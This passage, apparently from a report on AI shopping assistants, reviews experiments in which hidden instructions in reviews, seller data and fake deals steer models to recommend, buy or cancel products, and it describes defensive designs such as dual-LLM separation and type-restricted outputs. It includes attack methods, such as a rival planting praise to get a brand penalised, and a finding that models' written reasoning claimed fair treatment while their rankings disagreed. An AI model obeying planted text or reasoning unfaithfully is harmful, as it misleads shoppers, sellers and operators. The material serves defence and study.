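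Adding guidance to the developer's instructions helped only partly. Telling Opus to ignore injections raised the Edifier figure from 8% to 20%. Telling it instead to judge products by measurable features such as battery life, water resistance and price raised the figure to 36%, and using both instructions gave 34%. On Sonnet, the warning about injections made no real difference, while the instruction about features brought the figure to 22%.

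Paeng also had the two models check each document for injections and write out their reasoning before ranking the products. Both found the injection in every run, and in 96% of runs they wrote that the earbuds would be treated fairly. But Opus recommended the earbuds in 4% of runs and Sonnet in none. When Opus reasoned about the unaltered documents, in a slightly different format, it recommended them in 72% of runs. An operator who read the reasoning to check whether the brand had a fair chance would have wrongly concluded that it did.

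### When a rival writes the praise

Opus receives the same text whoever wrote it, so a rival could try to harm Northmoor by publishing a review of its kettle that contains an instruction to recommend the kettle. The rival wouldn't need Northmoor's password or access to its product page. On Amazon, other sellers may also be able to contribute to the page itself if the brand isn't registered.

Anyone who found the instruction would probably suspect Northmoor, since it appears to benefit. If a marketplace then penalised Northmoor, the penalty would add to the damage the rival intended. To avoid this, the marketplace would need to know who wrote the text before punishing anyone.

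The attack could also backfire on the rival, because the same text would have helped Northmoor on the OpenAI models that Paeng tested. An outsider often doesn't know which model an assistant uses. Amazon's assistant uses several, so one review there might move the kettle up in some answers and down in others.

Paeng did not test the attack on a live assistant. The altered review was also one of only four documents about the Edifier earbuds, while a popular product may have hundreds of reviews and pages. The experiment makes the attack plausible but does not show how often it would work.

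The results are a reason for operators to remove the instruction before the model reads it, rather than rely on the model to ignore it. On Opus, the brand would have lost 26 points if the operator had dropped the entire altered review, compared with 46 if the review was left in. Removing only the added sentences would have avoided the loss by restoring the original review, if the software could find them.

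### StakeBench: harm to shoppers, sellers and platforms

Some assistants also browse shops and place or cancel orders based on what they read. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced StakeBench, which tests such agents in a working imitation of an online shop. An agent receives an ordinary shopping task and encounters hostile text along the way. In the main tests, the attacker can submit only reviews, ratings and seller-supplied product data, as real reviewers and sellers can.

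The team grouped 12 kinds of harm by who suffers them. They tested two agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with two 2025 models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The next table shows the average for each agent, with NanoBrowser first.

| Who suffers | Kinds of harm | Attack succeeded | Shopper's task disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper | Unwanted purchases, altered orders, disclosure of personal or payment data | 50% and 50% | 19% and 19% |
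| Seller | Misleading reviews, manipulated ratings, malicious cancellations, inflated orders | 60% and 57% | 35% and 39% |
| Platform | Fake official notices, unauthorised actions, skipped steps, endless loops | 48% and 46% | 35% and 35% |

The rows overlap because most attacks on a shopper or seller also harm the platform. For example, an agent that obeys a fake official notice and cancels an order harms the seller and weakens trust in genuine notices. The platform figures are averages over four kinds of harm, so they don't give the share of all runs in which the platform was harmed.

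Wang and colleagues measured attack success and task disruption separately because a shopper may notice only the disruption. Attacks involving unwanted purchases and misleading reviews often succeeded without disrupting the task, so a shop that checked only whether its agent finished the task would miss them.

The software around the model also affected the results. With NanoBrowser, attacks through shop content succeeded in 42% of runs on GPT-5 and 69% on Gemini. With BrowserUse, the figures were 53% and 54%. Changing the model therefore changed the success rate by 27 points in NanoBrowser and by less than one point in BrowserUse.

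Attacks worked best when the attacker's goal was close to the shopper's. In one set of purchase tests, BrowserUse followed the attack in 71% of runs when the attacker's product was in the category the shopper had asked for, in 31% when it was in another category, and in 6% when the attacker wanted something other than a purchase. The corresponding figures for NanoBrowser were 79%, 28% and 28%. A seller trying to win a sale from a competing product in the same category is in the most favourable of these positions.

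The team also tested whether agents compare a review with its rating. A hostile review written to get an order cancelled succeeded in 56% of runs on GPT-5 when its rating was low, but in 19% when the rating was high. On Gemini, it succeeded in 86% either way. Comparing the two gives little protection even on GPT-5, because the reviewer chooses both the rating and the words.

BrowserUse followed the attack in 71% of runs that started at the shop's home page and in 97% of runs that started at the hostile text. Many of the attack's failures from the home page happened before the agent reached that text. An agent that navigates better could therefore follow attacks more often without being easier to influence.

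Wang and colleagues selected their attacks after trials on two other models and discarded many candidates, so the rates don't estimate how often an arbitrary hostile review would work. They used GPT-5 to judge the results, and its decisions about attack success matched those of human reviewers about 91% of the time. They did not test defences.

A smaller experiment left the text unchanged and added false promotional claims to the picture of a 15-can pack of Diet Pepsi. The agent then chose that pack in 77% of runs, up from 10%. When the page also showed a low rating for the pack, the agent chose it in 23% of runs. The agent was reacting to a misleading offer, which a filter for hostile text wouldn't detect.

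### A false offer without an instruction

Manic (2026) tested misleading offers on newer models in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*. He published the test on his own site, No Hacks, in November 2026, and Search Engine Journal republished it. The test isn't peer-reviewed, but he has released the requests and answers so others can check them.

Manic asked nine models to buy six kinds of Christmas present. For each present, he invented ten listings, identical except for one feature each, such as a better rating, a lower price or a full refund. He wrote them in the format Shopify uses to send products to AI agents. The models could search the listings, ask the shopper a question and buy.

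One listing, the fake deal, had a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviews and cost between a fifth and a quarter of the usual price. The fake candle, for example, cost $6 and had a rating of 5.0 from 39,000 reviews, while the other candles cost $24 to $40. Only these figures made the listing appealing, and it contained no instructions to the model.

The nine models made 6,156 shopping runs, 3,240 of which included the fake. They bought it 1,202 times in those runs, which gives the 37% figure.

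| Model | Bought the fake deal |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 16% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 42% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet | 57% |
| Claude Haiku | 60% |

A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты покупают поддельные скидки в 37% случаев* (2026), gives the version number of both Opus and Haiku as 5.5. Manic can only guess why Opus avoided the fake in all 360 of its runs.

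The models bought the fake in 19% of runs when the shopper stated no preference, 40% when the shopper wanted the very best present, and 53% when the shopper wanted the best value. They bought it in 65% of runs when it came first in the list and 34% when it came later.

In 315 runs, a model wrote that a deal looked suspicious, and in 137 of those it bought the fake anyway. Before buying a fake air fryer, Claude Sonnet wrote that the price was so low that "it could be a trap". The models never asked the shopper about the suspicious deals in those 315 runs; the ten questions they did ask were all about slipper sizes.

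A seller couldn't simply enter such a rating on Amazon, but could in ChatGPT's product feed, which accepts the merchant's own figures. The low price could even match the price at checkout, because a dishonest shop could charge $6 and send nothing.

The models had no way to look up the shop or verify its reviews, so they could judge the offer only by how plausible it seemed. Manic also tested them directly rather than through the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude apps, which may have additional checks. The 37% is therefore not an estimate of how often shoppers using those apps would lose money.

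Another listing in every set carried an instruction, hidden from people, telling AI models to choose it. Models did so in only 14 of the 6,156 runs, all with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. A model that resisted this instruction could still accept a false offer. Claude Haiku never chose the listing with the hidden instruction but bought the fake deal in 60% of the relevant runs.

They don't show whether the hidden instruction lowered the listing's chances, as it might have in Paeng's test, because an ordinary listing would hardly ever have won even without the instruction. When the fake deal was absent, the best-rated listing won 78% of purchases and the cheaper one 16%.

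### Why the models differ more clearly than the rates

All these tests found large differences between models under the same conditions, and so did Zscaler's test of 26 models with a fake payment page. Models from the same company also differed. In Manic's test, the model that never bought the fake and the one that bought it most often were both Anthropic's. Within each company, the most expensive model did best in that test, but OpenAI's cheap, fast model did better than its middle one.

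Models can choose different products even when no one has tried to influence them. Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog* describes an earlier test in which three Claude models received the same 20 genuine products for each of six searches and never all preferred the same one. For coffee beans, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 favoured a dark roast with the most reviews, while Opus 5 chose a medium roast in 48 of 50 runs. So if the recommended product changes after an operator switches models, that change is not evidence of an attack.

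Comparing rates from one test to another is much less informative. A figure of about 40% appears in all three of the main tests, but it has a different meaning in each:

| Result | What the model or agent did | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 40% for GPT-4o-mini in Paeng's test | Named the product as one of two recommendations | 17% with the original review |
| 42% for NanoBrowser with GPT-5 in StakeBench | Carried out what the attacker wanted, such as cancelling an order | No equivalent rate without an attack |
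| 39% for GPT-6 Luna in Manic's test | Bought the fake deal | 10% if it had chosen among the ten listings at random |

No model appears in more than one of these tests, so a difference between two tests' results could come from the models, the task or the seller text. In Manic's test, changing only the shopper's wording moved the average by 34 points, more than the difference between most pairs of models in his table.

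How much an attack can change a model's recommendations also depends on the brands on offer. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) describes a test in which three models chose among ten skincare brands, one real and nine invented, that differed only in name. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. An instruction that promotes an unknown brand has to overcome this preference, while one that promotes a famous brand may add little because models already recommend that brand so often. In Paeng's test, Haiku recommended the AirPods in 90% of runs before any change, so an attack could have raised that rate by at most ten percentage points.

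## A product recommender designed to limit what retrieved text can do

Because models react differently to hostile text, an operator may prefer a design that protects shoppers whichever model it uses. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that untrusted text can take control of any model that reads it. They describe six designs that restrict what the model can do afterwards, so that the text can't trigger a harmful action. They discuss ten applications, including a product recommender, but ran no experiments.

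### The recommender and its attackers

A shopper gives the recommender a product category, such as toasters. The recommender searches one online store, and a language model reads the customer reviews and summarises the benefits and drawbacks of each product. The recommender can't buy anything or use other tools, so hostile text can do harm only through the answer.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider two kinds of attacker. A reviewer can plant an instruction that promotes one product or discredits others. A shopper can type something that makes the assistant misbehave, then embarrass the store by publishing a screenshot.

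They don't consider hostile text in product descriptions. For another application, a furniture shop's customer-service chatbot, they rate the risk from the shop's own data as low, because the company could probably find the employee responsible. That assumption doesn't hold at Larkfield, where suppliers and apps wrote most of the kettle record. A shop like Larkfield should treat descriptions as cautiously as reviews.

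### Raw reviews, citations and separate readers

The simplest design puts all the reviews into one context and has the model summarize them. It needs no effort from the shopper, but a single review can affect what the model writes about every product. The systems tested by Paeng and by Yin and colleagues also put text about competing products into one context.

A second design, data attribution, makes the model cite a passage from a review for each benefit and drawback. A shopper could then see that the word "quiet" comes from one customer's remark. But the shopper has to read the passages and perhaps count them, since one point may come from a single review and another from fifty. The citations can be wrong. Even a correct citation supports only what the model wrote. It doesn't explain why the model left out a competitor, so the shopper may not notice an instruction to discredit that competitor.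 Attackers can also learn which passages the model tends to cite and write reviews to match.

The third design, map-reduce, takes its name from a method of dividing work among many computers. For kettles, it could work like this:

1. The shopper chooses a few categories, such as "good price", "easy to use" and "quiet", possibly from suggestions by the model.
2. A separate copy of the model reads each review on its own and reports only which categories the review supports.
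3. Ordinary software combines the reports and recommends the products with the best totals.

A hostile review can make the copy of the model that reads it report that the kettle fits every category, as an enthusiastic ordinary review could. But the hostile review can't affect how the other copies read other reviews, so an instruction to discredit a competing kettle doesn't change that kettle's total.

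The drawback is that the recommender ignores anything outside the chosen categories. If several customers complain that the lid sticks but nobody included lids as a category, the recommender doesn't take their complaints into account. Shoppers who know little about kettles are the most likely to leave out a useful category.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also want to limit the influence of any single review. Suppose each review is converted to a score from 0 to 10, and every honest review of a kettle scores 8. If one review is hostile and scores 0, the average falls to 7.8 when there are 40 reviews in total, and to 6 when there are only four. The median, or middle score, stays at 8 in both cases, but it wouldn't protect against someone who posted most of the reviews. Neither calculation works for the product description, because each record has only one.

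### Returning numbers and choices instead of sentences

Map-reduce is a special case of the dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. It stores its result in a variable that the privileged model can pass on without reading it. This works well for an email summary that goes directly to the user, but badly for shopping, because the privileged model can't use reviews to choose a product without reading any of the information in them.

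Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let the quarantined model send information back, but only in four forms:

| Type | Example for the kettle |
|---|---|
| Whole number | Power of 3,000 watts |
| Decimal number | Capacity of 1.7 litres |
| True or false | Switches itself off after boiling |
| Choice from a fixed list | Body made of steel, glass or plastic |

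The developer writes and checks the list of choices in advance, so an attacker can't add an instruction to it. The quarantined model may return several values, but the developer keeps the number small so that nobody can encode a message in a long series of numbers. Jacob and colleagues restrict the model's answers to the required format with structured outputs, a feature of most commercial models.

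### The WebShop experiment

The team tested the method in WebShop, a simulated online store with about 1.2 million products copied from real websites. The test set has 500 instructions, each asking for a product with certain features and a certain price. WebShop has no customer reviews, so the team had GPT-4o write some. GPT-4o also chose the shopping agent's actions.

In the attack, a malicious reviewer tries to reduce a competitor's sales. For each instruction, the team added hostile text to one randomly chosen review of the product the agent was supposed to buy. In the protected version, the quarantined model converted each review into two whole numbers, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for how relevant it was.

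The team ran each instruction five times and counted a result if it occurred in three of the five runs. An attack succeeded if the agent bought the right product without the attack, but visited that product's page and then bought something else when the attack was present.

| Result | Unprotected agent | Protected agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task fully completed, without an attack | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Attack succeeded | 31.7% | 0% |

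The protection did not reduce performance in this test. The protected agent completed 112 of the 500 tasks (22.4%) and the unprotected one 109 (21.8%), a difference too small to suggest an improvement. Both rates are low because WebShop is difficult; an earlier agent trained specifically for it completed 28.7%.

But the test is weak evidence of how much useful information the two numbers keep, because WebShop scores a purchase by the features and price in the instruction, and an agent that ignored the invented reviews might have done just as well. The team also treated only reviews as untrusted, so a seller's description, including any instruction in it, would still reach the privileged model as ordinary text.

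The method reduced performance more in a task that depends heavily on written explanations. Jacob and colleagues also tested an agent that repairs software from bug reports, where the privileged model had no access to the report itself. The share of bugs it fixed fell from 68.3% to 45.0%. In an earlier version of the paper, which used a simpler design, the share fell from 49.7% to 14.6%. The team attributed that drop to the loss of context that the reports had provided in ordinary language. A shopping assistant's performance could fall as much on questions that depend on explanations, which WebShop doesn't test.

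### Restricting the kettle record

For the kettle, the model that makes the recommendation could receive these values instead of the full record:

| Part of the record | What the recommending model receives | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Title | A record number, which software later replaces with the title | Details that appear only in the title |
| Bullet points and description | Noise in decibels, height in centimetres, material from a list, automatic switch-off | Cleaning advice, explanations and unusual features |
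| Brand and category | Choices from fixed lists | Brands missing from the list |
| Price, capacity, power, stock and rating | The same numbers | Nothing |
| Delivery date | Number of days until delivery | Nothing important |
| Reviews | Scores for fixed categories | Problems that nobody expected |

Someone has to create these lists for every kind of product. Shopify already has a taxonomy with over 10,000 product categories and over 1,000 attributes, many with predefined values. It allows custom values too, which a developer would have to leave out or match to an approved choice. OpenAI's *Feed Reference* defines fields for a product's weight, dimensions and condition, and for whether the seller accepts returns.

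These values are enough for the model to answer "Which quiet kettle under £40 would suit a small kitchen?" by comparing prices, noise levels and sizes. It would receive none of the sellers' free text that made up most of the context in the original example.

The answer could still use complete sentences. For a tool that compares job applicants, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that the privileged model write a template with blanks, which software then fills with values from the quarantined models. A kettle template could give the difference in noise between the recommended kettle and the next best one.

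Other questions need the free text. A shopper may ask how to remove limescale, why customers returned the kettle, or whether someone with weak hands can open the lid. The quarantined model could answer from the description or reviews, and the software could show its answer directly to the shopper, labelled with its source. Hostile text could still make that answer wrong, and bad cleaning advice could be dangerous. But the hostile text couldn't affect the ranking, because the recommending model would never read the answer.

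### Why a false value gets through

The seller claims that the kettle boils in 60 seconds. The quarantined model returns 60, a valid whole number, and the recommending model may then rank the kettle as the fastest. The restriction on types doesn't prevent this because the claim contains no instruction to remove. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give the example of someone misleading a stock-trading agent with many negative posts about a company. The fake deal in Manic's test would also get through, since it relied only on numbers.

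An instruction can also produce a false value by telling the quarantined model to return 60 regardless of the description. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes this weakness in dual LLM systems, where injected text can cause a wrong answer that the fixed plan then uses. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) similarly explains that the dual LLM pattern protects the order of an agent's actions, but untrusted content can still influence the values used in them.

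Protecting the order of actions helps a great deal when an attacker wants an agent to send an email or delete a file that the user never mentioned. A recommender is supposed to choose a product, so an attacker only has to change which one. The 0% result in WebShop doesn't rule this out, because the planted text was meant to make the agent avoid the product, and the team counted only completed diversions to another purchase. A review written to get a support score of zero could still lower the product's chances of being chosen, as an honest bad review would.

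Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, explains that checking a value's name and type doesn't establish whether its source had the authority to set it. His system lets a value from untrusted text fill only the specific field the developer has approved it for. A shop could apply the same rule to the kettle. The seller's description could fill "noise claimed by the seller", but never "noise measured by the marketplace" or "average rating". The recommending model would then receive the figure labelled as the seller's, though the figure could still be false.

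Software can sometimes test the figure itself. It could reject the 60-second claim by checking it against the kettle's power and capacity, but it can't calculate the noise level from the other fields, so checking that would require a measurement. Barcode checks are also limited. OpenAI requires a valid check digit, a final digit calculated from the others, which catches many typing errors but not a genuine number copied from another kettle.

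### Holding free text until someone checks it

An operator can also keep new or edited text out of the index until a person or program has checked it. If Fernway had exported only approved descriptions, the hostile sentence would not have reached ChatGPT in the overnight file.

Google holds some products while it reviews them. According to Google's *Check product visibility and status in Merchant Center*, an initial review happens when a merchant is new or uploads product data for the first time. It can take three to five days for ads and a few weeks for other features, such as free listings. Google says changing the product data during a review may delay it further. These pages don't establish that Google holds every later edit, or that AI Mode waits for the review.

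The cost rises quickly in a large catalog. Shopify reported in 2025 that it processed over 10 million product updates a day. Many of these may change only a price or stock level, which could go live without a person reading them. Suppose that one update in ten changes free text, and that a person needs one minute to check each change:

| Changes that a person checks | Number per day | Eight-hour shifts needed |
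|---|---|---|
| All changes to free text | 1,000,000 | 2,083 |
| Those a detector flags, if it flags 4% | 40,000 | 83 |
| A random 1% | 10,000 | 21 |

The 4% is close to the share of honest records that Yin and colleagues' trained guard wrongly flagged in a realistic mix. If people read only the text a detector selected, they would avoid most of the work, but any hostile text the detector missed would go live. Reading a random sample instead would miss about 99% of hostile edits.

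Holding text also delays honest corrections. If Northmoor discovers that its cleaning instructions are unsafe, the old instructions stay in the index while the new ones are on hold. An operator could remove text as soon as a seller withdraws it and hold only new text.

### Indexing only approved fields

Deciding once which fields the assistant may read takes much less work, since the decision applies automatically to every later update. A shop could index the kettle's capacity and material but exclude internal notes, tags and image descriptions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest something similar for a booking assistant, which would see when a user is free but not the descriptions of calendar events.

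OpenAI's feed leaves out review text but still requires a free-text description, so excluding fields reduces untrusted text without eliminating it. If a shop excluded descriptions too, its assistant couldn't answer the question about limescale.

The shop could instead have a quarantined model extract approved values from each description whenever the seller edits it, rather than every time a shopper asks a question. Shopify already does much of this work, using language models to assign categories and extract attributes such as colour and material. These and related tasks take 40 million model calls a day, covering about 16 billion tokens. Shopify found commercial models too expensive at this volume, so it trained smaller open models. But its models also write standardised titles and summaries of descriptions, and this free text could carry over a seller's wording.

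### Recording who wrote each field

A record of authorship lets a shop treat text from a supplier more cautiously than text from its own staff. For each field, it could store the account, the app or feed that made the change, the time, and any earlier text that the author used. The earlier text is important for AI-written summaries because when Larkfield's writing app rewords Northmoor's 60-second claim, Northmoor is still the source of the claim. Santos-Grueiro's system tracks this kind of influence and rejects a value for a protected field if its origin is unknown.

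CaMeL, a research system based on the dual LLM pattern, shows one way to keep such records. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), it tags each value with where the value came from and who may read it. Ordinary software sets the tags, so hostile text can't change them by manipulating a language model. A shop should likewise keep its authorship records outside the text the model reads, because *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) shows that forged data fields can weaken defences that rely on punctuation or labels to mark trusted data.

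Existing platforms keep some of this information. Shopify's catalog system records every product change, though Shopify's description of it doesn't mention whether it also records who made each change. Google's Merchant API distinguishes the primary feed from supplemental ones, but a single feed may contain text from several people.

At 10 million updates a day, a shop that kept a 1,000-byte record of each would add about 10 gigabytes a day, or 3.7 terabytes a year, which a large platform can afford to store. It may be harder to get every supplier, agency and app to pass on accurate information about authorship. The records also can't distinguish a thief from the account's owner, but they would let Northmoor find everything written from Brightwell's account since the theft.

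### Removing a seller's text quickly

Removing a product quickly limits the damage when the other controls fail. This requires a delete command that reaches the index, because leaving the product out of the next file can be slow, as with OpenAI's 14-day limit. Stripe's *Catalog feed* describes a column where a merchant can mark a product for deletion from the data Stripe sends to AI agents.

When a merchant deletes product data through Google's Merchant API, the change may take several minutes to appear in the processed product, according to Google's reference page, *Method*. The delay also applies to Merchant Center's own record, and AI Mode could take longer. The merchant has to specify whether the data came from the primary or a supplemental source, so if Northmoor's agency had added a bad answer through its supplemental file, Northmoor would need to know that before it could delete the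 right data.

A record is harder to delete fully once the platform has combined it with others. Shopify groups listings of the same product from different shops and merges their descriptions into one record for other systems to use. If Larkfield and ten other shops sell the kettle, a sentence from one shop may end up in the description for all eleven. To remove that sentence, the platform must delete the shop's listing, rebuild the merged description without it, and update every index that holds a copy.
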